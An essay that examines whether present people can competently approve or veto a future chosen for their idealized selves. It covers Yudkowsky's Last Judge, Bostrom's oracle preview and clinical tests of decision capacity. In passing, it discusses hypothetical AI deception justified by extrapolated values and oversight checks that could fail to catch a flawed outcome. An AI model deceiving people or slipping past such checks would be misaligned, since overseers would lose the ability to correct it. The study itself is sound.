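# Whether present people can competently judge outcomes built for their idealized selves

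## Why an outcome chosen for idealized selves might be shown to actual people first

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some proposals in the field would have a very powerful AI act on the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought better, rather than on their current wishes. The best known is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Yudkowsky also considered having living people look at the future the AI is about to bring about, and approve or reject it before the AI acts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later worked out this step in more detail. These people would lack the extra knowledge and reflection that were the reason for consulting improved versions of them, so it is unclear what their verdict would be worth.

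The *actual self* is the person with their present knowledge, values and limits. The *idealized self* is the same person imagined with more knowledge, better reasoning and fuller reflection. *Extrapolation* is the procedure for working out, from the actual self, what the idealized self would want. The *outcome* is the future or plan that the AI would bring about based on that extrapolation. *Ratification* is a review in which actual people approve or reject the outcome beforehand. The *judge* is whoever gives the verdict.

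### Extrapolated volition

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find no orange juice, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because you think he would want it if he knew what was in the refrigerator. You have corrected one belief in your model of his mind and worked out what he would then want. Yudkowsky calls this wish the friend's "volition" and distinguishes it from the decision a person announces.

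In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky extends this from one mistaken belief to the whole person, and from one person to humankind. He asks what people would wish if they "knew more", as in the lemonade case, if they "thought faster", which also covers thinking better and for longer, and if they were more the people they wished they were. To illustrate the last of these, he imagines Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at his earlier self, so the extrapolation leaves out the killing. Finally, Yudkowsky asks what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together", since a person who did all his reflecting alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

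"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree and where it can predict them with some confidence. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused one in 60%. Yudkowsky calls the procedure an "initial dynamic" because the first thing it produces may replace it. The idealized selves might want a different AI, a constitution, or no AI at all, so a judge who waits to see the outcome cannot know in advance what kind of thing it will be.

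Yudkowsky uses "distance" to measure how far apart the actual and extrapolated selves are. It combines how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual self with how firm the steps leading to that wish were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument, but the wish would then seem obvious. At long distance, the actual self would find the wish incomprehensible. The lemonade is at short distance and Fred's change of heart about Steve is at medium distance. To illustrate a larger gap, Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want an AI to have. Even if teaching succeeded, Fred would need years of it before he could answer, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise the person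 he had become.

If every outcome lay at short distance, ratification would be close to a formality, because somebody could explain the outcome and the judge would agree. At long distance, explanation fails by definition. Yudkowsky offers some protection with a rule that distance should weaken "do this" much faster than it weakens "don't do that", so that an AI would rarely push people into something they could not understand. But a few pages later he says the initial dynamic might or might not contain his rules about influence, so a judge could not count on them.

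Nobody is proposing to run CEV soon. Arbital advises against it as the goal of a first advanced AI, and in a note added there in 2023, Yudkowsky doubts that humans of ordinary intelligence should try to implement it at all, even with a long time to deliberate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV's standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. If an AI concluded that idealized humanity endorses some kindly deception, it would therefore deceive people and be correct by that standard.

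### The Last Judge

A similar worry leads Yudkowsky to consider a check. He asks what happens if the initial dynamic "works as designed, but not as planned" and harms people. Unlike a machine with an ordinary coding fault, this one would follow its specification exactly, but the specification would fail to capture what its designers meant. He thinks this could happen to any initial dynamic, including his own.

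In an example that Yudkowsky calls a real possibility, 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might agree on a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule would pass because the selfish majority would lose nothing by it. Yudkowsky refuses to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the AI beforehand. He argues that doing so would amount to the programmers taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. He would instead require somebody to look at the result and approve it before it takes effect.

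Yudkowsky's Last Judge is a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the extrapolated outcome and returns a single bit, either approving it or stopping it. The judge can't send back corrections, because that would steer the future by the judge's own actual preferences, which extrapolation was meant to avoid. For the same reason, Yudkowsky allows the programmers an off switch but no way to steer the outcome.

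One reason to show the outcome to actual people first is that their reactions do not depend on the extrapolation procedure having worked. CEV already contains a check of a kind, since the extrapolation searches for things that people would later regret and changes course before they happen. Arbital also describes a vote in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors passes or rejects the extrapolated volition of everyone. These idealized voters would not have actual people's ignorance and are supposed to think better, but the same procedure produces both them and the proposal. If a fault in the procedure drops some part of what people care about, it may drop it from both, and the proposal will pass.

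Yudkowsky did not commit to a Last Judge. He thought that a finished theory of safe AI would settle whether one was needed, and that the problem deserved a separate essay. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, and he applied this to checking too. Before builders set an AI irrevocably in motion, he thought, they should have verified that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. Once an AI has met that condition, a human judge's verdict adds something only if the judge can catch errors that the AI would miss.

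Yudkowsky also acknowledged how hard the judge's cases could be. For example, an AI that extrapolated each infant strictly as an individual might find no wish to become an ordinary human adult, and might send the infants off to develop into something else. The Last Judge would see weeping parents, along with learned philosophical arguments that all was well, and would have to decide whether this was a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky did not expect this outcome, but he added that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

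### Bostrom's ratification

Yudkowsky's paper does not explain how the judge "peeks". Bostrom (2014) supplies the mechanism in *Superintelligence*. He lists four things that the builders of a superintelligence must settle: its goal, its decision theory, its way of forming beliefs, and ratification, his term for whether people review its plans before it carries them out.

Bostrom illustrates this with two AIs. The first is a "sovereign", which acts in the world on its own account, and its goal is to carry out humanity's CEV. Before switching it on, the builders make an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what would happen if they ran the sovereign's code. The oracle might not manage a detailed prediction, but it would probably do better than its builders, and Bostrom remarks that if even a superintelligence could predict nothing about the code, it would be crazy to run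 it. The oracle then helps the reviewer explore the forecast. It might show pictures of the future and give the number of sentient beings alive at different dates, with their average, highest and lowest well-being. It could also supply biographies of representative individuals and point out features that the reviewer would never have thought to ask about but would consider important once they came up.

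Bostrom argues that a preview could expose a mistake in the design or the code while there is still time to scrap it. He wants ratification used to lower the chance of catastrophe, not to perfect the details. He sees drawbacks to previewing, including that factions who could see the verdict in advance might stop deferring to it. On balance, he still thinks it prudent to use a preview if one is available, with a simple veto that the reviewer could use only a few times.

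The two-machine arrangement has a clear advantage over a sovereign that describes its own plans, because a fault in the sovereign's goal need not affect the forecast. But the judge sees only the oracle's description of the outcome. For the sake of the example, Bostrom assumes that the builders have already made a safe oracle, and the arrangement depends heavily on this assumption. The oracle must be accurate, and it must also be able to identify the facts a person would care about so that it can point them out.

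*Superintelligence 15*, a post from an online reading group on the book, raises this difficulty for an AI that previews its own actions. Any summary of the future has to leave out most of it, and if the AI has misunderstood someone's values without realizing how, it has no reason to mention the detail that would ruin the outcome. The preview helps only when the AI can tell that a feature might trouble people but is unsure whether it would. So a judge may easily notice a ruined planet but miss that something is lacking from a pleasant one. A separate oracle helps only to the extent that it understands human values better than the sovereign does, and if the builders knew how to give it that understanding, they would presumably have given it to the sovereign too.

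A later forum post, *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, argues that this safeguard does not make it any less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. According to the post, nobody has a reliable way to distinguish a good aim from one whose achievement would be far worse than extinction. Ratification might partly solve this problem, since people who cannot assess an aim in the abstract may still recognise a terrible result when they see it. How often they would do so depends on their abilities as judges.

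### Competence and entitlement

Bostrom's own argument for consulting idealized wishes seems to count against letting the judge, who knows less, overrule them at the last moment. Under his principle of epistemic deference, people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are probably, on most topics, more likely than ours to be true.

I think the best answer is that deference makes sense only if the machine is answering the question people meant to ask it, and the judge is there to check that. The judge need not be wiser than the idealized selves to do this. Fred, the hunter-gatherer in Yudkowsky's example, does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, and he could not begin to design an AI. He would still not want one that turned the solar system into paperclips, and if someone managed to convey that outcome to him, he could correctly reject it. But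 he might just as firmly reject the life of the educated Fred he would have become, and he could be wrong to do so.

A judge can raise a *false alarm* by rejecting an outcome that is in fact good, or give a *false approval* by accepting one that is in fact bad. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who have built a superintelligence to carry out their CEV. If they look at the result, they may recoil from a future without glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, an unforeseen flaw may turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky is certain that something in even the best future would horrify people now, so a judge cannot tell from horror alone whether an outcome is good or bad.

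*Competence* here means the ability to answer a particular question about a particular outcome well enough for the answer to be used. It depends on the question as well as the person. The same judge might reliably tell whether everyone in the forecast is in agony but be very bad at judging whether an unfamiliar kind of family is a good one.

Entitlement, the right to decide, is separate from competence, since a person can have either without the other. Yudkowsky discusses both without separating them. He holds that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept Fred's decision. He bases this on the limited competence of Fred's friends, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too ready to interfere for each other's good, and he warns that different precautions apply to a superintelligence. For humanity as a whole, he expects direct voting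 to take over once people know enough and are wise enough, which makes their power to decide depend on their competence. Until then, he suggests that it might be fitting for the AI to say nothing to someone who disagrees with what the CEV does, though he also denies that the CEV has any moral authority and sees no duty to change his own opinions to match it.

The Last Judge would be unelected and chosen only for competence, which here means tolerance and breadth of mind. A vote of all humanity would have a far better claim to decide but might well judge worse. Many people will feel that an outcome imposed on everyone needs everyone's consent, however well they judge, and they may be right. But that consent would not remove the danger that ratification is supposed to guard against, because people with every right to approve a future could still approve a ruinous one.

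### A test case: everyone is uploaded

Yudkowsky lists things that might shock present people, including the possibility that everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not. He does not define "uploaded", but it usually means having one's mind transferred to a computer, which then runs it in place of the brain.

Suppose the extrapolation has worked, this is the outcome, and the idealized selves approve of it. Many actual people would refuse if asked today. Some would believe that the upload would be a copy and that they themselves would be dead. Others might accept that they would survive but object to the compulsion, or simply find the prospect repellent. The idealized selves have presumably considered all of this and still approve, for reasons that an actual person may or may not be able to follow.

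The judge cannot assume that the extrapolation worked, and has only a forecast with pictures, biographies and figures for well-being. An extrapolation that was wrong about whether an uploaded mind feels anything could lead to the same plan. If the oracle made the same mistake, its forecast would include the same cheerful biographies.

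## Choosing the question, and the ability it requires

A Last Judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, but Yudkowsky never settles which question the judge is answering. In one passage, the judge decides whether the grief of the infants' parents is a reason to shut the AI down. In another, the judge looks at the extrapolated answer and "checks it makes sense". An outcome could make sense and still give a good reason to shut the AI down. The question also determines how much ability the judge needs, which matters for the argument that ratification is pointless.

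### The competence dilemma

The argument runs as follows.

1. If actual people judge outcomes well, extrapolation is unnecessary. The builders could ask people what to do, and ratification would have nothing to check.
2. If extrapolation is necessary, that is because actual people judge outcomes badly.
3. People who judge outcomes badly cannot reliably ratify one.
4. So ratification is either idle or unreliable.

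"Judging outcomes" covers two different abilities. To do without extrapolation, people would have to produce a good outcome themselves, by thinking of it among all possible futures and working out how to bring it about. Ratifying an outcome only requires them to recognize whether it is good once they see it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. If somebody opens both boxes, he will see at once which one he wants. People might likewise need an AI to find a good future but still be able to recognize it afterwards, in which case the check would be neither idle nor unreliable.

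Recognition is not always easier, though. If box A holds a piece of glass cut to look like a diamond, Fred needs a jeweller's knowledge even with both boxes open. Similarly, nobody could sensibly propose compulsory uploading, or recognize it as good, without knowing whether an uploaded mind feels anything. The dilemma holds where producing and recognizing an outcome depend on the same missing knowledge.

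Recognizing a bad outcome also takes less ability than recognizing a good one, because a judge can reject an outcome for one glaring fault. To be sure that an outcome is good, the judge has to rule out every serious fault, including those nobody thought to look for.

Some people think the rest of humanity is too rotten to extrapolate. They imagine something vile that extrapolated humanity might want, and say "Yuck". Yudkowsky replies that extrapolation draws on the part of a person that says "Yuck" to the imagined outcome, not the part that dreamed it up. The standard by which someone finds other people rotten must also have come from a human mind, so it is available for an AI to extrapolate.

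If he is right, anyone who trusts extrapolation must accept that actual people have some ability to recognize a bad outcome. The idealized selves get their standards from actual people. If actual people's reactions to outcomes were pure noise, extrapolating from them would only produce more noise.

But the remark does not prove that the reaction is accurate. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate the reaction because he expects more knowledge and thought to change it, sometimes a great deal. The people in his example invented the outcome themselves, so they know what they are reacting to, whereas the judge reacts to somebody else's description of a world that nobody has seen. A judge who feels no disgust may have missed what would have caused it.

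### Four questions to put to the judge

The easiest question to answer is *Do I want this now?* The judge needs to know what they want and to understand the outcome well enough for the wish to be about it. Asked about compulsory uploading, many people would say no, and they would be right about what they want. But the builders would learn little from that answer about whether the extrapolation had worked, because they ran it expecting idealized selves to want some things that actual people do not. Fred, for example, would truthfully say that he wants box A. An enthusiast for uploading would truthfully say yes even if uploaded minds felt nothing. The question is better for finding out whether people consent. Someone who believes that nobody may upload another person by force, however good the outcome, needs to ask only this question.

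Answering *Is it good for me?* takes far more knowledge. The judge has to know what the life on offer would be like and have some view of what makes a life go well. In the upload case, the judge must also know whether they would still exist after uploading. A careful judge might say that uploading would be good if the uploaded person is conscious and is the same person, and that otherwise it amounts to death. That seems a competent answer, but a judge restricted to a single bit cannot give it because it is conditional. The question also leaves out everyone else. An outcome could be good for the judge and terrible for the beings whom the selfish majority in Yudkowsky's example create and torture.

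The judge could instead try to answer *Is it what my idealized self would want?* The extrapolation is supposed to answer this question, and the dilemma applies fully to it. Yudkowsky wants the AI to approximate, roughly, what a person would believe if they were given new knowledge, sat and thought for a year, and had fifty years of growing up. A judge would have to predict the result from their present state, and there may not be a single result. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases in which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable or random, and he thinks that different possible versions of an educated Fred would probably build different AIs.

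Even a judge who could answer this question perfectly might mislead the builders. Yudkowsky says that a solution acceptable to humanity as a whole may not match the best decision of any individual. The judge could therefore correctly say that their idealized self would want something else, even if CEV had chosen the outcome exactly as its designers intended.

Some cases are easy to judge, such as the lemonade. A judge who could inspect the procedure might also see that it was not extrapolating anybody. Yudkowsky imagines a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves, and Fred could object to that without knowing anything about AI. Uploading is harder to judge, because whether the idealized self would want it presumably depends on what that self has learned about consciousness and survival, which the actual judge does not know.

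The last question is *Has something gone plainly and disastrously wrong?* To answer it, the judge needs some idea of what counts as a disaster, which most people have, and a forecast that is accurate about whatever would make the future disastrous. They don't need to know which future is best, or what they would want after fifty years of growing up. Of the four questions, this one comes closest to Yudkowsky and Bostrom's purpose of stopping a catastrophe. The extrapolation is still needed, because a judge who can recognize a ruined future may have no idea how to choose among the others.

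Asking only whether anything has plainly gone disastrously wrong gives the wrong answer in one version of the upload case. If uploaded minds feel nothing, the outcome is about as disastrous as possible, because everyone has died and nobody has replaced them. But the forecast could look the same whether or not they feel anything, so a judge who keeps to the question will say that nothing has plainly gone wrong. The compulsion is plain, but people will disagree about whether it is a disaster or an acceptable tradeoff. A cautious judge might reject the outcome because they cannot rule out that everyone would be dead. That judge has switched to a stricter question, *Can I be sure that nothing has gone disastrously wrong?*, and it is hard to think of an unfamiliar future that would pass.

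### How doctors test the ability to decide

Doctors regularly have to judge whether a patient is competent to accept or refuse treatment. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her foot. Her surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor has known her for 15 years and thinks she has become confused over the past year and may be depressed. The fact that most people would choose the operation does not settle whether she is competent to refuse it.

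The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed the most influential account of what she has to be able to do. She must express a choice, and she must understand the information her doctors give her, which they can check by asking her to put it in her own words. She must appreciate her situation, which means accepting that the information is true of her and that the likely consequences would happen to her. She must also reason about the options, comparing them and giving reasons for her preference. Appelbaum stresses that this last requirement is about how she decides, not what she decides, because patients have the right to make unreasonable choices.

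Interviewers often test the four abilities with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer tells the patient about their condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, with the risks and benefits of each, and then asks questions. According to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, each answer earns 2 points if adequate, 1 if partly adequate and 0 if inadequate. The maximum scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The manual gives no overall score or pass mark, so somebody still has to decide whether the patient is competent.

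Two studies of people with Alzheimer's disease show what the reasoning score involves. In *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, interviewers checked whether the patient named consequences nobody had mentioned. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, they also considered whether the patient expected any effect on everyday life, and whether the final choice followed from the patient's own explanation.

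A psychiatric diagnosis alone does not show whether a person has these abilities. *The MacCAT-T* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1997) compared psychiatric inpatients with people in the community who had no mental illness. The patients did worse on understanding and reasoning as a group, but many of them did as well as the community group.

Assessors do badly without a structure of this kind. Appelbaum reports a study in which five physicians watched videotaped assessments and rated the patients' competence. Their agreement was no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In related work, giving physicians specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46. In another study, researchers estimated that up to 48% of 302 medical inpatients were not competent to consent, and the teams treating them had noticed only about a quarter of the patients who lacked competence.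 This evidence suggests that anyone who sets up a ratification should write down exactly what the judge has to be able to do before assessing the judge.

Ordinary consent can also rest on limited understanding. For *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (2026), Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues interviewed 56 patients in Germany who had consented to treatment but not yet started it. The patients averaged 3.33 out of 6 for understanding and 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning, but did better on appreciation, at 3.46 out of 4. Many did not know whether their disease was curable, and hardly any mentioned that they could choose treatment for their symptoms alone.

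The test has no validated cut-off, so these scores do not show that the patients were incompetent. But the patients had a strong reason to pay attention, and their doctors were explaining treatments that other people had already had. A judge is unlikely to take in more from a forecast of the whole human future than these patients took in from their doctors.

### Giving the same test to an outcome judge

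A judge who only has to approve or reject an outcome may still struggle to express a stable choice. Appelbaum notes that frequent reversals can indicate incapacity when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them. A healthy judge might also reverse repeatedly, approving after one biography and rejecting after the next, because each shows a different part of the outcome. The answer the builders got would then depend on when they stopped asking.

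The builders could check whether the judge understands the outcome by asking the judge to describe it in their own words. This works for a leg amputation because the surgeon knows the right description. At medium or long distance, the builders may not understand the outcome any better than the judge does. Just as a doctor has to tell a patient what will probably happen without treatment, the judge also needs to know what will happen if they reject the outcome. That could be anything from another attempt by the same builders to a worse AI from somebody else.

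Appreciation is harder still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman who can repeat that her surgeons think her feet are gangrenous and that she may die, yet talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She may well lack appreciation, because she doesn't believe what she has repeated. Someone judging an outcome could fail in the same way, by repeating that everyone will be uploaded without believing that it will happen to them and their children.

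But suppose the judge says, "That won't be me. I'll be dead, and a copy will be living my life." This does not by itself show a failure to appreciate the facts, because nobody has established that an upload is the same person. In the case of the gangrenous feet, the doctors know what is wrong and can see that the patient does not recognize it. The judge is closer to another of the encyclopedia's examples, a Christian Scientist who rejects her doctor's view because she believes that only prayer can heal her. Clinicians try to distinguish such a patient from one who is deluded, and they do not treat her disagreement alone as incapacity. If the builders marked the judge down for denying survival, they would be writing their own answer into the test.

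The bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock ask for more than belief. They hold that a person should appreciate what it would be like, and "feel" like, to be in the possible future states. Someone judging an outcome would seem to need this more than a patient does, since the outcome replaces a whole way of life. But psychologists have found that most people are poor at predicting how future events will make them feel, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a test demanding this kind of appreciation would disqualify too many patients. In medicine that is a reason to relax the test, because any acceptable account of capacity must count most adults as capable most of the time. Ratification has no such requirement. There may be outcomes that no actual person is competent to judge, and relaxing the test would not make anyone competent.

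Finally, the judge has to reason. Most people could give grounds that fit their own values, and an interviewer could check that the verdict followed from them. This check cannot show whether the values themselves need correcting. The encyclopedia describes a study by Jacinta Tan and colleagues of ten young women with anorexia nervosa, who scored about as well on the MacCAT-T as healthy people. Yet they told the researchers that being thin mattered more to them than family, work or life itself. Critics argue from cases like this that the four abilities are not enough. Defenders worry that assessors who are allowed to reject a patient's values will override anyone whose choices they dislike.

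There are good reasons not to judge a patient's values when assessing competence. The woman with the ulcer is deciding about her own leg, and her wish to die with her body intact can be reason enough, even if almost nobody shares it. Someone who refuses uploading because they want to keep their body may be reasoning just as well, and has as strong a claim to have that refusal respected. But as a Last Judge, that person would be deciding for everybody, and fuller knowledge might change their wish to keep their body. The four abilities may be enough to entitle a person to answer *Do I want this now?* for themselves. A judge looking for disasters needs those abilities too, but must also be right about the outcome, which no part of the interview measures.

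### Whether the bar should rise with the stakes

Appelbaum thinks that the woman is competent if she has the four abilities, but he would require a relatively high level of performance because her life depends on the choice. The bioethicist James Drane argued for this "sliding scale" in the 1980s, as did Buchanan and Brock. On their view, people assess capacity to balance a patient's freedom against the harm a bad decision could do them. As the possible harm grows, the patient should have to show more ability before others accept the decision. A patient might then be competent to accept a safe, life-saving treatment but not to refuse it, since a mistaken refusal would be fatal.

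Mark Wicclair, another bioethicist, objected that a doctor who dislikes a refusal could cite the risk to justify a standard of competence the patient can't meet. A promise to respect competent patients' choices would then do little to protect them. A low standard for agreement can also be abused, because it lets a badly confused patient count as competent as long as they agree with the doctor. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert find it odd that a person could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. They argue that the point of finding someone competent is to let that person decide either way.

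The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is no worse at it when her place at chef school depends on the result. The critics conclude that competence does not vary with risk. Supporters of the sliding scale can agree that her ability stays the same but still say that nine out of ten is good enough for breakfast but not for the entrance test. Wicclair and several other critics accept a weaker rule: the required ability stays fixed, but assessors need stronger evidence of it when more is at stake.

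The stakes of ratification are so high that the sliding scale may require more ability than any actual person has. When a patient lacks the ability to make a decision, a substitute makes it instead. The obvious substitute for someone judging an outcome is their idealized self, but the judge was supposed to be checking that self's choice.

Doctors usually question a patient's refusal more closely than an acceptance, because they presume that the recommended treatment is good for the patient. In ratification, the judge is there to test whether the proposed outcome is good. An approval may be irreversible, while Yudkowsky says that a "No" before the AI is set irrevocably in motion leaves humanity "no worse off than before". If he is right, which depends on how much harm delay and a false alarm would do, a yes should require more ability than a no, the reverse of the usual practice in medicine.

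The weaker rule seems more useful. The builders could fix the question, decide what ability it takes, and then demand very strong evidence that the judge has it. For example, they could show the judge forecasts containing disasters that the testers already know about and count how many the judge catches. This would be fair evidence that the judge can assess outcomes involving agony or extinction, but no evidence that the judge can assess uploading, because the testers do not know whether a world of uploaded minds is a disaster.

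## Presenting an outcome that is too complex or too alien to take in

Even a judge who would recognize any disaster on sight can only react to what the builders show. Somebody has to reduce a whole future to something one person can read, watch and ask questions about, and that person then has to make sense of it.

### Size, missing concepts and missing experience

If an outcome contained eight billion lives, roughly as many as there are now, a judge who spent one minute on each would need about 15,000 years. Yudkowsky thinks the future could hold trillions of lives or far more. The judge will therefore see only a tiny selection of the outcome or a drastically condensed version of it.

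A judge may also lack the concepts that the outcome depends on. If Fred, the hunter-gatherer, watched a film of programmers building an AI, he would see people sitting in front of lights. A longer film would not help him, because he would have to learn what a computer is. The missing concept may be a reason for wanting something. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves attach a huge value to cheesecake for no reason we can comprehend. A judge could see every cheesecake in that future and still not know whether the future was good.

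Some things are hard to convey even to a person who has all the concepts. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, which no lecture could have taught her.

Selecting material better would help when an outcome is too large to take in, and teaching would help when people lack the concepts to understand it. But teaching can't replace missing experience, as in the case of Mary, who has been taught everything about color but has never seen it. Compulsory uploading presents all three difficulties. It involves billions of lives, it depends on a disputed idea of what makes someone the same person, and nobody has experienced it.

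### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot rationally choose an experience of this kind by imagining it. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she considers a couple deciding whether to have their first child. As advice books recommend, they think carefully about what being parents would be like for them.

1. To choose rationally, a person has to estimate, at least roughly, how good each possible result would be. They then weigh each result by its probability and pick the option with the highest expected value.
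2. In this decision, the value of the results depends mainly on what it would be like to live through them.
3. Having a first child is "epistemically transformative", meaning that nobody can know what it is like before doing it.
4. A childless person therefore cannot assign even a rough value to having a child.
5. Anyone who decides on this basis is not choosing rationally, whether they have the child or stay childless.

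The argument relies mostly on its fourth step. Because Mary doesn't know how red will look to her, she also doesn't know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how intensely. Her guess might turn out to be right, but Paul says that wouldn't make it reasonable.

Decision theorists have rules for choosing when you don't know the probabilities, such as maximin, which is to pick the option whose worst result is least bad. Paul replies that maximin still requires a value for each result. If you split the result of eating Vegemite, an Australian spread, into "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting", you would still need to know how delicious or how disgusting.

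An experience can also be "personally transformative", meaning it changes what a person cares about. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. As a human, this person cannot know what a vampire's experiences are like. Becoming one might also change the preferences they would have used to judge the choice.

Paul's conclusion covers only choices people make by considering what the result would be like for them. Someone who rejects uploading because it is wrong to force it on anyone does not rely on imagining an uploaded life. Nor does a judge need to imagine anyone's inner life to see that a planet is empty. The argument most weakens answers to the question *Is it good for me?*, because a judge who answers it by imagining life as an upload has no experience of that life to draw on.

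### Estimating the value of an unknown experience

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject the fourth step. They distinguish knowing what an experience is like from estimating how good or bad it is. Most people have never been tortured, but they know enough to refuse to be tortured for a couple of dollars.

They describe several sources of evidence, including the testimony of people who have had the experience. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet that gives every visitor a very rare experience. Thousands of people have been inside, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary can reasonably expect to value it too, although she has no idea what happens inside. If half the people who try durian like it and half feel sick, she can assume even odds for herself and decide whether to take the risk.

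Behaviour is also evidence. Anyone can see that a dog bounding along a beach is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also reason from similar experiences. Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, so a person who hates anchovies and soy sauce will probably hate it.

Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence about major life choices is often thin or contradictory, and that changing preferences cause trouble. They regard these as familiar problems that can arise without any new kind of experience.

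Their reply seems right about torture and Vegemite, but a judge of uploading has much less evidence. No uploaded person exists to give testimony. The oracle can supply biographies in which uploaded people say how happy they are, but these are only its predictions of what people would say. The builders could get real reports by uploading some volunteers and interviewing them, but a program that copied a person's habits of speech and felt nothing might give the same reports. Evidence from behaviour has the same weakness, and the judge could not argue from similar experiences without assuming that an upload has experiences at all.

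### The testimony of people whose values have changed

Even where witnesses exist, their approval can be hard to interpret. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2013), an earlier piece with the same title as Paul's article, calls parental testimony unreliable. A parent may say she is happier than she would have been without her child, but she may no longer be able to imagine that other life well enough to compare the two.

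The experience can also change the standard by which the witness judges it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other, including the healthy child she could have had. She would then be glad she had not waited, but that does not seem a good reason to conceive now.

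Pettigrew discusses the same problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that a nudge may pass this test simply because it changed the person's values. Similarly, if an outcome for all humanity gave everyone new values that fitted it, everyone in the forecast would praise it.

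In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of different selves with different values. His solution to a decision of this kind is to combine the values of his past, present and future selves in a weighted average.

Suppose a judge's present self rates uploading 2 out of 10, and the uploaded self would rate it 9. Both the present self and a later self who was never uploaded would rate staying in a body 6. If present and later selves count equally, uploading scores 5.5 and the judge should refuse it. If the later self counts twice as much, uploading scores about 6.7 and the judge should accept it. Pettigrew spends the second half of his book discussing these weights.

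To use this method for ratification, someone would have to decide how much weight to give the present self, and the builders have an obvious interest in that decision. The judge would also need to know that the uploaded self's figure was 9. Paul doubts that anybody could know this beforehand, and here the figure would have to come from the oracle. Pettigrew's average is more useful when people know roughly how their values will change but don't know which values to follow.

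### Callard's aspirant

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), the philosopher Agnes Callard uses "aspiration" to mean deliberately trying to acquire a value that one does not yet fully understand. She distinguishes it from "self-cultivation", in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. For example, she gave up being a vegetarian to be a good guest of her relatives in Hungary. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what she would gain.

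Her attempt to become a classicist was different. When she began her doctorate at Berkeley, she could have said only that she wanted "a fulfilling life". She could see something good in the life of a classicist, though not exactly what. Its value became clearer as she did the work. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. In time she came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and responsible for passing the texts on.

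In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that someone who is learning to value something acts on a special kind of reason. A person learning to appreciate classical music, for example, knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. She has more to go on than Mary in the black-and-white room, because she already grasps part of the music's value.

A judge might partly grasp an unfamiliar outcome in this way, for example by finding something admirable in a strange form of family life and wanting to understand it better. But Callard spent years learning about the classics, and her career as a classicist ended early. An aspirant can keep checking whether the value is really there and give up if it isn't, while a Last Judge who has to answer yes or no after looking at a forecast can't.

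Callard also says she assumes the changes she discusses are for the better. That is reasonable in an essay about what a liberal education does for students, but the judge has to find out whether a change is for the better. Someone who gradually learns to admire a cruel institution may also feel that they are coming to see its value.

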